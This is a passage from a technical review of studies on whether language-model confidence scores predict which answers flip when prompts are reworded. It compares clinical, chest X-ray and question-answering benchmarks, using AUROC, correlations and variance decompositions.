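A different kind of calibration does determine how often answers change. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) studies image classifiers trained several times and treats their predictions as votes. The votes are calibrated if, whenever a given share of the classifiers choose a label, that label is right in the same share of cases. The expected disagreement between two randomly drawn classifiers then equals the expected error rate of one. For example, with two labels, if a share *q* of the votes goes to one label, two random votes differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A random vote is wrong with the same probability, because calibration means that label is right in a share *q* of such cases.

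The theorem also applies when the votes come from different wordings of a prompt instead of from retrained models. Suppose the 20 errors under each prompt fall on different questions. The prompts then agree on 60 questions, where they are always right, and split evenly on 40, where each is right half the time, so the votes are calibrated. Two random draws from the two prompts disagree on 20% of questions, which equals the error rate. They don't disagree on 40% because half the time both draws pick the same prompt. If the errors fall on the same questions instead, no answer changes between prompts. The votes are then unanimous on every question but right on only 80, so they are overconfident. The confidence from a single run is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

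### Whether uncertainty follows instability in practice

This arithmetic doesn't rule out that flips in real models occur mostly among uncertain answers. Alkaeed and colleagues provide what looks like direct evidence against that possibility. They tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 200 medical questions, each reworded in up to ten ways. After checks by language models and a clinician, 1,761 rewordings remained. For each question, they measured how often the answer flipped and how much the confidence changed on average. They report that changes in confidence were only weakly associated with flips.

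But Alkaeed and colleagues measure how much the top-ranked answer's probability changes between wordings, which is different from confidence in a single run. This change can be zero even when the answer flips, as when a paraphrase moves the model from 0.55 on one option to 0.55 on another. It can also be large when the answer stays the same, as when that answer's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60. The boundary argument predicts many cases of the first kind. So the association between flips and changes in confidence might be weak even if low confidence on the original wording were a good predictor of flips.

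The same study gives better evidence that the models' confidence was badly calibrated. On the harder of the study's two tests, Qwen 2.5 3B had an average confidence of 0.90 but an accuracy of 0.40. That gap alone doesn't make its confidence useless for finding answers that change when the prompt is reworded.

Ganesh and colleagues found signs that uncertainty follows stability more closely than it follows correctness. For each of 16 models, they calculated several uncertainty scores under the default prompt. They then compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, and of answers that were stable across prompt versions and answers that were not. Entropy differed clearly between stable and unstable answers on all three main benchmarks (*p* < 0.001). It differed clearly between right and wrong answers only on Wiki-FACTOR (*p* = 0.06 on TruthfulQA and 0.40 on Med-HALT).

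They conclude that such scores detect consistency and not correctness. The claim about correctness is too strong, because a test on 16 averages can easily miss a real difference, and some of the other scores did separate right from wrong answers on Med-HALT. The *p*-values also don't show how many unstable answers a threshold would catch. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that uncertainty and prompt stability are unrelated. If anything, it suggests that a score that predicts accuracy poorly can predict flips better.

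Research on retraining has found something similar. Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested classifiers with a built-in method for estimating their own uncertainty. These classifiers sometimes produced more conflicting predictions than ordinary ones, but their uncertainty estimates still helped to identify which predictions would conflict.

### The clinical abstraction study

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested the relationship on tasks like those a deployed system performs. They work at Century Health, whose CHARM system extracts facts from patient records. Two of their three tasks use MedAlign, a public collection of requests that clinicians wrote about real patient records. In the applicability task, the model decides whether the record contains what is needed to carry out the request. In the correctness task, it decides whether clinicians would accept another model's response. Both tasks have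 two possible labels. In the third task, the model identifies the type of multiple sclerosis from the company's own neurology notes, with six possible labels. The team used at most 100 items for applicability, 200 for correctness and 100 for multiple sclerosis.

A language model wrote three paraphrases of each prompt, so an item's flip rate could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These paraphrases reworded the instructions that all items share, whereas in the chest X-ray study each question had its own paraphrases.

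The team got label probabilities only from the models it ran on its own computers. Commercially hosted models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, returned only a label, and for these the team used the flip rate as the measure of uncertainty. That may be reasonable in practice, but it cannot show whether uncertainty predicts flips, because the two are the same number.

For the models with available probabilities, Kolbeinsson and colleagues planned to correlate each item's flip rate with the size of its conformal set. They said in advance that a positive correlation would suggest that standard uncertainty estimates partly account for instability. A low correlation, or none, would imply that calibration and prompt stability are "distinct phenomena" and that developers should optimise each independently.

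One problem with this framing is that a correlation can be both positive and low, and the team set no threshold for choosing between the two readings. Another is that it treats a correlation, which measures discrimination, as evidence about calibration. The study lists ECE among its metrics but gives no ECE value in its results, so its claim that models can appear well calibrated yet remain fragile is supported mainly by the argument above.

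### Prompts with similar accuracy

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested whether more accurate prompts are also more stable. They wrote several equivalent prompts for Llama 3 70B on the applicability task, then measured each prompt's accuracy and its average flip rate over three paraphrases. Prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates. Some accurate prompts were unstable, and some less accurate ones were fairly stable.

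This is expected from the limits on flips, since an accuracy of 80% allows anywhere from 0% to 40% of answers to flip. The result supports measuring stability, and the team builds on it in a further experiment that optimises prompts for stability as well as accuracy. But it involves no uncertainty estimate, so it does not show whether confidence would have revealed the unstable answers.

Some of the spread may also come from the test's small size. With 100 items and a true flip rate of 15%, chance alone would typically move the measured rate by two to four percentage points. Each prompt had its own three paraphrases, so one bad paraphrase could make a good prompt look unstable. If two paraphrases flipped 3% of answers and the third flipped 45%, the average would be 17%. Across different models, accuracy and stability did tend to rise together, and larger models were usually better on both.

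### Margin and flips in MedGemma

The experiment relevant to confidence used MedGemma-4B, the small medical model from the chest X-ray study, on the applicability task. Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared each item's margin under the base prompt with its flip rate. Items that never flipped had margins close to 1, the maximum. Items with higher flip rates had a lower typical margin, and their margins varied more.

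The Spearman correlation between margin and stability was 0.204, with a *p*-value of 0.056. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The *p*-value means that if margin and stability were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 5.6% of the time. Kolbeinsson and colleagues call the correlation modest and the evidence borderline, and conclude that certainty alone is not a reliable proxy for stability.

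The announced measure was conformal set size, but the study does not report its correlation with flips. The margin was probably the better choice. With two labels, a set can contain zero, one or two labels, and any single cutoff produces only two of these sizes. If the cutoff admits labels with a probability of at least 0.3, a confident answer gets a set of one and an uncertain answer a set of two. If the cutoff is 0.7, which can happen when the model is right on more than about 90% of the calibration items, a confident answer still gets a set of one, but an answer with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets an empty set. The most uncertain items would then have the smallest sets, and the correlation with flips could be negative even if uncertainty predicted flips perfectly. The margin can take many values, and it always shrinks as uncertainty grows.

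If the test was two-sided, a correlation of 0.204 with a *p*-value of 0.056 implies about 88 items. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.40, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a fairly substantial one. The planned test would have had even less power, because using half the items to choose the cutoff would have left only about 50 for the test itself. With that many items, only a correlation above about 0.28 would have been significant at the 5% level.

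The correlation's maximum possible value is also well below 1, because all the items that never flip are tied. Suppose one item in ten flips, and those items all flip equally often. Even if each of them had a smaller margin than every stable item, the Spearman correlation would be only 0.52. So 0.204 understates how well the margin separates the two groups, by an amount that depends on how many items flipped. The *p*-value accounts only for the choice of items. All the items used the same three paraphrases, and a different three might have given a different result.

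Kolbeinsson and colleagues set out two readings beforehand, and the result fits "partly" better than "distinct". The correlation has the sign the boundary argument predicts, and its confidence interval barely includes zero. Missing the 5% threshold does not show that two things are unrelated. To support independence, a study would need a correlation close to zero and enough items to rule out a larger one, about 400 for an interval of ±0.1.

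## The view that uncertainty must be measured across paraphrases

The chest X-ray and clinical abstraction studies both computed uncertainty from one wording of each prompt. Other researchers argue that uncertainty can show which answers are unstable, but only if it is measured across several wordings of the same prompt.

In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 whether the rapper Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar, who is 17 years younger. GPT-3 wrongly answered "no", with a probability of 92%. When they tried four paraphrases, it answered "no" to two, at 97% and 95%, and "yes" to the other two, at 83% and 94%. Repeating the original question would have revealed little of this variation, because about nine samples in ten would still have been "no", and more samples would only have measured the 92% more precisely.

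The case is extreme. Assuming the remaining probability was all on the other answer, the paraphrase that got "yes" at 94% moved the difference between the two logits by more than 5, about three times the average shift in MedGemma. Gao and colleagues chose this case to motivate their method, so it shows that resampling can miss instability, but not how often it does.

### Splitting the variance

Cox and colleagues develop this idea in the most detail in *Mapping from Meaning*. The right answer to a question depends on what the question means, so they define a model's uncertainty about it as an average over all the ways of wording it, and they assume that every wording counts equally. Drawing more samples from a single wording only gives a better estimate of how the model answers that wording.

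Their procedure therefore takes *n*ₚ paraphrases of a question and draws *n*ₛ answers to each. It converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers in which answers with similar meanings lie close together, so that "USA" and "the United States" count as nearly the same. The law of total variance then splits the spread of the answers in two:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *w*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *w*]),

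where *Y* is an answer and *w* the wording. The first term on the right is the average variance among answers to the same wording, or sampling uncertainty. The second is the variance between the average answers to different wordings, or paraphrase uncertainty. An embedding has many dimensions, so Cox and colleagues add up the variances of all of them.

The answers in the invented example below are yes or no, counted as 1 or 0, so they need no embedding. Each question has two wordings, with six answers per wording.

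| Question | "Yes" to wording 1 | "Yes" to wording 2 | Variance within wordings | Variance between wordings | Share between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| C | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The total variance is 0.25 for every question. Testing either wording alone would have shown all of that variance on question A but none on question C, where the model would have looked certain.

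The last column is what Cox and colleagues call ρᵤ, the share of total variance that comes from wording. Their formula adds a tiny constant, ε = 0.0001, to avoid dividing zero by zero:

ρᵤ = (variance between wordings + ε) / (total variance + 2ε).

A model that ignored wording would still score above zero, because the averages of small samples differ by chance. The average of *n*ₛ answers has 1/*n*ₛ of the variance of a single answer, so Cox and colleagues use 1/*n*ₛ as the baseline, which is 0.17 with six answers per wording. This baseline is accurate when there are many wordings. With only two, the score computed as in the table averages 0.09 by chance alone.

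### Results for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

Cox and colleagues kept the number of answers fixed and changed how many wordings they came from. They used 1,000 questions from each of two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and repeated each run five times. They refer to their measure of success as calibration, but it is AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. These are the results for GPT-3.5 when total variance serves as the uncertainty score:

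| Wordings × answers to each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
| 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

One answer to each of six wordings worked at least as well as twelve answers to a single wording. The benefit of varying the wording depends partly on the uncertainty score. With plain entropy, using six wordings improved the TriviaQA result from 0.743 to 0.782 but brought no improvement on Natural Questions.

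The team also compared Llama 2 Base, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained further on human feedback. The AUROC columns compare one wording with six, using twelve answers in total.

| Model and test | AUROC, 1 × 12 | AUROC, 6 × 2 | ρᵤ, 2 × 6 (baseline 0.167) | ρᵤ, 6 × 2 (baseline 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.340 | 0.528 |
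| Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 | 0.380 | 0.535 |
| Base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.255 | 0.534 |
| Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 | 0.321 | 0.546 |

Paraphrases hardly helped the base model but helped the chat model by four or five points. The chat model also had a higher ρᵤ throughout. Cox and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback makes a model more sensitive to wording.

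The AUROC gains support this better than ρᵤ does, because the constant ε can inflate ρᵤ. If all twelve answers to a question are the same, both variances are zero and the formula gives ε/2ε, or 0.5. That is three times the baseline, even though wording made no difference. A chat model that ignored wording but gave twelve identical answers to 64% of the TriviaQA questions would score 0.38, the figure in the table, if that figure is an average over questions. Chat models tend to repeat their answers more than base models do, which may explain part of their higher ρᵤ.

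With six wordings and two answers to each, the baseline is 0.5, and identical answers can't inflate the result. The gap between the two models then shrinks from 0.040 to 0.007 on TriviaQA and from 0.066 to 0.012 on Natural Questions, whereas a real difference should shrink by at most 40%. All four values exceed 0.5, so wording had some effect on both models, but the evidence that it affected the chat model more is weak. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) handles a similar problem more safely by marking the sampling variance as undefined when a model refuses to answer, so that a refusal isn't counted as perfect stability.

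Splitting the variance also requires repeated answers to each wording. One answer to each of six wordings is the most accurate way to use six samples, but all the variance then falls between wordings, and the part due to chance can't be separated out. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of robustness to prompt changes, therefore describes its estimate of the variance due to wording as an upper bound. Chance can account for much of the variance. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences among repeated answers to the same prompt accounted for 34% of the variance in how many ideas the models produced, and the prompt accounted for 4%, although those prompts were different instructions, not paraphrases.

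### Counting agreement

Other methods count how often the answers agree instead of measuring their variance. Gao and colleagues' method calculates confidence in the original answer as its average similarity to the paraphrases' answers, giving more weight to paraphrases closer to the original question. In the Jay-Z example, two of the four paraphrases gave the original answer, so the confidence falls from 0.92 to 0.50.

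Across five models and four sets of questions, this roughly halved ECE compared with other methods, and the benefit levelled off at about five paraphrases. Rewording accounted for only part of the improvement, because Gao and colleagues also adjusted the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random as it rises, and found that higher temperatures lowered ECE. Cox and colleagues later found that paraphrasing and raising the temperature both improved AUROC, but only raising the temperature reduced accuracy.

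In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) switched off sampling, so a repeated question always got the same answer. They rephrased each multiple-choice question ten times, took the most common answer, and used its share of the ten answers as the confidence. They tested three small open models on three question sets. In all nine combinations, this share separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities from the original question did. For Mistral-7B on the harder ARC questions, AUROC rose from 0.741 to 0.847.

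But accuracy fell in eight of the nine, and for Mistral-7B on those questions it fell from 74% to 60%. Some of the AUROC gain may therefore be spurious. A bad paraphrase can scatter the answers and cause an error on a question the model would have got right in its original wording. Because that error has low confidence, it is easy to detect, which raises AUROC. The mean squared error of the probabilities, which also accounts for accuracy, was lower for the token probabilities in seven of the nine.

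Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the method should work, similar to the boundary argument. Suppose a paraphrase shifts the difference between the two leading logits by a random amount that follows a standard logistic distribution, which is close to a normal distribution with an *s* of about 1.8. The share of paraphrases that get the leading answer then equals the softmax probability of that answer for the average wording. An answer with a probability of 0.95 would flip under one paraphrase in twenty.

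This explains how a user without token probabilities could recover them by rephrasing. It also supports the view that a single run is enough, because if the assumption holds and the base prompt is worded typically, ten paraphrases give only a rough estimate of a number that one run already provides. Rephrasing can add information only where the assumption fails, for example when some questions are much more sensitive to wording than others with the same margin.

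*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses nine paraphrases and several answers to each. Its score measures whether similar wordings get similar answers. With GPT-3.5, the score predicted errors better than seven other methods on all five tests. On four of them, its lead in AUROC was 0.05 or less, about the size of the reported margins of error. On the fifth, the broad knowledge test MMLU, its AUROC was 0.780, compared with 0.648 for the best competitor. This fell to 0.604 when each wording was answered only once, so on MMLU, at least, changing the wording was not enough without resampling as well.

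### Newer models

All these results come from models several generations old. The nearest thing to a replication is Wang and Zhang's (2026) comparison of 24 methods, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. They ran two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2, and GPT-5-mini on 500 questions from each test, with five answers to each question. SPUQ and Inv-Entropy used answers to the original question and four rewrites, while the other sampling methods used five answers to the same question.

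The table shows the AUROC for correct answers, averaged over the four models. SelfCheckGPT counts contradictions between answers, and embedding similarity measures how close their meanings are.

| Method | Question reworded? | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | no | 0.782 | 0.803 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Embedding similarity | no | 0.766 | 0.773 | 0.757 | 0.765 |
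| SPUQ | yes | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.728 | 0.776 |
| Inv-Entropy | yes | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.706 | 0.756 |

On average, rewording gave no advantage over the best method that repeats one prompt. But SelfCheckGPT and SPUQ also compare answers differently, so the fairest comparison is between SPUQ and embedding similarity, which both use embeddings. In that comparison, rewording gains about four points on TriviaQA, close to the six that Cox and colleagues found with GPT-3.5, and two on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. It loses three on CoQA, where questions are part of a conversation about a text and a follow-up such as "And where?" may be hard to paraphrase without changing its meaning.

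The effect can persist in better models. With GPT-5-mini, SPUQ had the highest AUROC of all eleven sampling methods on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

Resampling one prompt still misses errors that the model repeats every time. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Models Hesitate*. They put 130 prompts to two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models, five times each, always in the same words. In 99 of the 520 cases, the five answers were not all the same, and 62% of the final answers in those cases were wrong. In the other 421, the model gave the same answer all five times, and 40 of those answers were wrong. So about two in five of all the errors occurred when the five answers matched. Arana and colleagues attribute these errors to systematic misconceptions.

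On the third view, rewording the prompts should have exposed some of the 40. A real misconception might survive any rewording, though, and the experiment couldn't test this because the wording never changed. Five samples can also miss uncertainty. A model that gives an answer with a probability of 0.9 will give it five times in a row 59% of the time, so the token probabilities may have shown uncertainty in some of the unanimous cases.

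### Dependence on the paraphrases

Measuring uncertainty across paraphrases can mislead when a paraphrase changes more than the wording. Yang and colleagues used a question about which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically. The correct option is saliva in the mouth. Mistral-7B, paraphrasing in a style they call expansion, rewrote the question as a longer one about which organ starts the process "through enzyme secretion". Two of the wrong options begin with the word "enzymes", so a model that switches to one of them has responded to a hint, and the switch is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording. Yet expansion was among the best styles at predicting errors.

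Song and colleagues go further and deliberately depart from the original prompt's meaning. One of their algorithms deletes keywords, replaces others with broader or narrower terms, and recombines pieces of sentences. It predicted errors better than ordinary paraphrasing did, which is a good reason to use it for finding errors. But its score doesn't measure prompt stability, because the inputs don't all mean the same thing.

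*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets stricter conditions, treating prompts as interchangeable only if the task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring all stay the same. The expanded digestion question might meet even these conditions, so someone still has to compare the prompts' meanings.

The choice of paraphraser also matters for formal guarantees. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) build conformal sets from scores combined over several paraphrases. A label that scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on three wordings gets 0.4 if they take the average and 0.9 if they take the worst case. They want the sets to maintain the guaranteed coverage when users reword questions, even though calibration used the original wording.

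Their proof requires that paraphrasing a paraphrase produce the same range of wordings, with the same frequencies, as paraphrasing the original. A paraphraser that makes text a little more formal each time would violate this. In their tests on seven multiple-choice datasets, coverage generally stayed near the target anyway. The prediction sets were up to four times smaller than sets built from raw probabilities, but most of that reduction came from a small classifier trained on the model's internal states. The paraphrases mainly made the prediction sets change less when questions were reworded.

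### Cost and access

Using six wordings takes six runs instead of one, plus the work of writing the paraphrases. If a hospital rewords only the instruction, it can reuse the same paraphrases for every note, but the model must still process each note six times. If every question is different, each needs its own paraphrases. Gao and colleagues point out that the runs can happen in parallel, so the user need not wait much longer, but this doesn't reduce the bill. Song and colleagues concede that cost may limit their method in practice.

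The case for querying a model with several paraphrases is strongest when a service returns only text. Its users can't compute a margin or an entropy from token probabilities, but they can reword the prompt and compare the answers. This works even with sampling switched off, when repeating the same prompt yields nothing new. The main version of Xin and colleagues' paraphrase-based method also needs the model's internal states and labelled examples, but they describe a variant for text-only services.

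Users can instead ask the model, in a single request, to list several possible answers and divide 100% between them. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, this predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.771, almost the same as SPUQ's 0.776 with five answers. Averaging such requests over five samples of the same prompt raised the AUROC to 0.825, so paraphrasing may not be the best use of five runs when the goal is to find errors.

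### Whether this is standard uncertainty quantification

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes black-box methods for language models as measuring how consistent sampled responses are. Wang and Zhang call stated confidence and sampling the two most widely used families of methods. Only two of the 24 methods they tested reword the question. Paraphrase sampling is therefore an established research method, but not the usual one.

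If paraphrase sampling counts as standard, then standard uncertainty estimates reveal instability almost by definition. In the Jay-Z example, two of the four paraphrases flipped the answer, and the confidence of 0.50 is one minus that flip rate. A team that computes this confidence has already run the model on several paraphrases, which a single-run estimate was supposed to make unnecessary. The team could report the flip rate directly, or use it as a check before releasing a clinical system.

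Uncertainty measured across paraphrases can predict flipped answers only for wordings that nobody has tried yet, and a handful of paraphrases is a small sample for this. If 15% of all possible paraphrases would flip an answer, five random ones will all leave it unchanged 44% of the time. To test the prediction, researchers would have to measure uncertainty on one set of paraphrases and count flips on another. The AUROC results for GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and the newer models don't test it, because they measure how well uncertainty predicts whether an answer is correct, and a model can give the same wrong answer under every wording.

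The closest evidence on flips comes from Sadanandan's small chest X-ray model, and it goes against the view. The margin from a single run identified unstable answers better than agreement across paraphrases did. But the model rarely changed its answers, which favours the margin in this comparison.

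## How well confidence predicts which answers flip

The two studies that measured this link most directly used different scales, so their results may not conflict even though they describe its strength differently. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that entropy identified unstable answers about chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.823, which they call strong. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.204 between margin and stability in clinical text, which they call modest. An AUROC of 0.5 and a correlation of 0 both mean no link, but other values must be converted before they can be compared.

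### One scale for both results

Suppose some of the *N* items in a test flip, and we rank all the items from most to least confident. If uncertainty predicts flips with an AUROC of *A*, the items that flip are on average *N*(*A* − ½) places further down the list than the stable ones. With an AUROC of 0.5 the two average positions are equal, and with an AUROC of 1 they are half the list apart.

The Spearman correlation between uncertainty and a yes/no flip indicator is that distance multiplied by the indicator's standard deviation, √(*q*(1 − *q*)), and divided by the standard deviation of the ranks, which is about *N*/√12. *N* cancels out, which leaves

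ρ ≈ √(3*q*(1 − *q*)) × (2*A* − 1).

In the chest X-ray study, *q* was 0.132 on PadChest, so the square-root term is 0.586. An AUROC of 0.823 therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.586 × 0.646, or about 0.38. If the same share of items flipped in the clinical text, the correlation of 0.204 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.67. The comparison is then between correlations of 0.38 and 0.20, or AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.67.

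An AUROC of 0.823 is considerably more useful than one of 0.67. Suppose the uncertainty scores of stable and unstable items follow two bell curves of equal width, and 13.2% of items are unstable. With an AUROC of 0.823, reviewing the most uncertain fifth of items would catch about 59% of the unstable ones, close to the 62% in the X-ray data. With an AUROC of 0.67, it would catch about 38%. Reviewing a random fifth would catch 20%.

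The conversion is approximate. It assumes that no two items have the same score and that each item either flips or doesn't. Kolbeinsson and colleagues instead used a flip rate with four possible values, though this difference hardly matters when most items never flip. The result depends more on the share of items that flipped, which they do not report for this model. The AUROC would be 0.77 if that share was 5% and 0.63 if it was 30%. The higher share is more plausible, because three larger models changed between 8% and 31% of their answers on the same task, and smaller models generally flipped more. So 0.67 may be slightly too high.

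The *p*-values make the two results look further apart than they are. In the X-ray study, the difference in entropy between unstable and stable items has a *p*-value below 10⁻²⁷, while the clinical study's correlation of 0.204 has a *p*-value of 0.056. Much of that contrast comes from sample size. With 861 items instead of about 88, the clinical study's correlation would have had a *p*-value of about two in a billion. Its confidence interval, about −0.01 to 0.40, also includes the X-ray study's 0.38.

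The conversion can also be applied to the unmodified models in the earlier draft of the X-ray study:

| Model and test | Unstable items | AUROC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RAD, unmodified, MIMIC | 30.8% | 0.881 | 0.61 |
| MedGemma with adapter, PadChest | 13.2% | 0.823 | 0.38 |
| MedGemma, clinical text | 13.2% (assumed) | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| MedGemma, unmodified, PadChest | 81.7% | 0.593 | 0.12 |
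| MedGemma, unmodified, MIMIC | 42.9% | 0.518 | 0.03 |

Kolbeinsson and colleagues mention no consistency training for MedGemma, so the last two rows are the closest comparison for their result. They found a stronger link between confidence and flipped answers in clinical text than either row shows. The draft's figures are uncertain, for the reasons given earlier, but two unmodified models tested on the same kind of X-ray questions differ far more than the two headline results do. Every correlation in the table is positive, so the studies differ mainly in how strong the link is, and the model and its training seem to account for much of that difference.

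### Prompt multiplicity

Ganesh and colleagues approach the question from research on multiplicity, which studies models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases. They apply the idea to prompts. A benchmark shows prompt multiplicity for a given model if at least two prompts get different answers to at least one question. Two further measures give the extent:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of questions whose answer changes anywhere in the set of prompts. If the set includes the base prompt, this is the share of items with at least one flip.
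- **Self-consistency** is the chance that two prompts drawn at random get the same answer to a particular question.

Suppose a model answers a question under 20 prompts, giving one answer 18 times and another twice. The question counts towards ambiguity, but its self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Ganesh and colleagues call a question prompt-sensitive if its self-consistency is below 0.8 and prompt-agnostic otherwise, so this one is prompt-agnostic despite two flips. If the split were 17 to 3, its self-consistency would be 0.745 and it would be prompt-sensitive.

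They tested 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, none newer than Llama 3, on eight benchmarks. These are the results for the three main ones:

| Benchmark | What changed | Versions | Standard deviation of accuracy | Ambiguity, range | Ambiguity, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | order of six worked examples | 50 | 0.7 to 1.3 points | 14% to 23% | 18% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | wording, by automatic paraphrase | 10 | 0.8 to 1.5 points | 37% to 48% | 40% |
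| Med-HALT | order of the answer options | 20 | 0.2 to 1.4 points | 31% to 70% | 51% |

On Med-HALT, ten of the 16 models changed their answer to more than half of the questions, while their accuracy hardly moved. Flip rates can't be compared between benchmarks, because the number of versions differed. Accuracy was not always stable. On FEVER, a test of whether claims are true, the standard deviation of Llama3-8B's accuracy was 12 points, so comparing accuracy across prompts would have revealed the instability. On another true-or-false test, six models changed their answer to every statement at least once in 50 versions, but they were about 50% accurate, the same as guessing.

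Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern with checked paraphrases and newer models. In the worst case, different wordings gave conflicting results on 47% of questions, but the team did not measure confidence.

### What the uncertainty scores separate

Ganesh and colleagues computed entropy and three other scores under the default prompt. Perplexity measures how improbable the text of the chosen answer is under the model's probabilities. The score they call surprisal compares the model's internal representation of the question with that of the question and answer together. For SelfCheck, they showed the model its chosen answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of "Yes".

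A Wilcoxon test, which compares paired values, showed whether the 16 models' average scores differed systematically between right and wrong answers, and between prompt-agnostic (stable) and prompt-sensitive (unstable) ones. The table gives the *p*-values:

| Score | Right vs wrong: TruthfulQA | Right vs wrong: Wiki-FACTOR | Right vs wrong: Med-HALT | Stable vs unstable: TruthfulQA | Stable vs unstable: Wiki-FACTOR | Stable vs unstable: Med-HALT |
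|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.899 | 0.039 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Entropy | 0.063 | <0.001 | 0.404 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Surprisal | 0.782 | 0.231 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| SelfCheck | 0.065 | 0.001 | 0.003 | <0.001 | 0.058 | <0.001 |

Eleven of the twelve tests for stability have *p*-values below 0.05, compared with six of the twelve for correctness. With 16 models, a *p*-value below 0.001 requires the averages to differ in the same direction in nearly all of them. The link between uncertainty and stability is therefore consistent across these models, but several belong to the same families, so they are not independent evidence.

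These *p*-values can't be converted to an AUROC, because a small gap that appears in every model would produce the same *p*-value as a large one. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that averaging hides some of the scores' predictive power, and say they wanted only to show which property the scores follow.

In a repeat of the analysis with a self-consistency threshold of 0.7, all twelve tests for stability gave *p*-values below 0.01. The *p*-values for correctness also changed, which is odd because the threshold doesn't affect whether an answer is right. For SelfCheck on Wiki-FACTOR, the value rose from 0.001 to 0.176. The results for correctness should therefore carry less weight than those for stability.

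A confidence score that tracks how stable an answer is across prompts will miss errors that the model repeats under every prompt. Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Most errors on TruthfulQA were repeated across prompts in this way. On Med-HALT, many more answers changed with the prompt, often from one number to another, such as one, one and a half, or two hours.

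Med-HALT's prompts differed only in the order of the options. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) attributes sensitivity to order to two causes. The model may be unsure which of its top choices is right, for example between "overpriced" and "expensive", and it may favour certain positions in the list. Confidence should reveal the first cause more reliably than the second. *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2024) uses sensitivity to order itself as a measure of uncertainty.

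### Confidence and sensitivity in ProSA

In ProSA, Zhuo and colleagues measured sensitivity with their PromptSensiScore, the share of prompt pairs in which only one prompt gets a right answer. Twelve templates make 66 pairs. If the model answers a question wrong with one template, 11 pairs are split and the score is 0.17. If it answers wrong with six, the score reaches its maximum of 0.55. A question that the model gets wrong with every template scores zero, even if the wrong answers differ.

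They report that confidence fell as this score rose, but they give no correlation coefficient. They also group questions by sensitivity, which shows how confident the model is on sensitive questions, but a hospital needs to know how many of its low-confidence answers are sensitive to wording. If few questions are sensitive, most low-confidence answers may still be stable.

ProSA's conclusion that sensitivity essentially reflects confidence is too simple, given a later analysis. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) treats the model as a mathematical function of its prompt. To a first approximation, an answer's log-probability changes between two prompts by at most the steepness of the function times the distance between the prompts. This upper limit correlated strongly with the PromptSensiScore. Like *s* in the boundary argument, the limit measures how far a new prompt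 could push the answer, and it doesn't include the margin.

Liu and Chu also found that the template usually affects the logits more than the question does. This may help explain why the link is weaker in clinical text, where the paraphrases changed the shared instruction, than in the X-ray study, where they changed individual questions.

### Flips that happen without rewording

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tests a larger commercial model and adds a control that the other studies lack. GPT-4.1 judged which of two fixed answers was better for each of 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. It judged each pair in both orders on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. The margin here is the distance of the average verdict from a tie, so it measures the strength of the stated preference, not a token probability.

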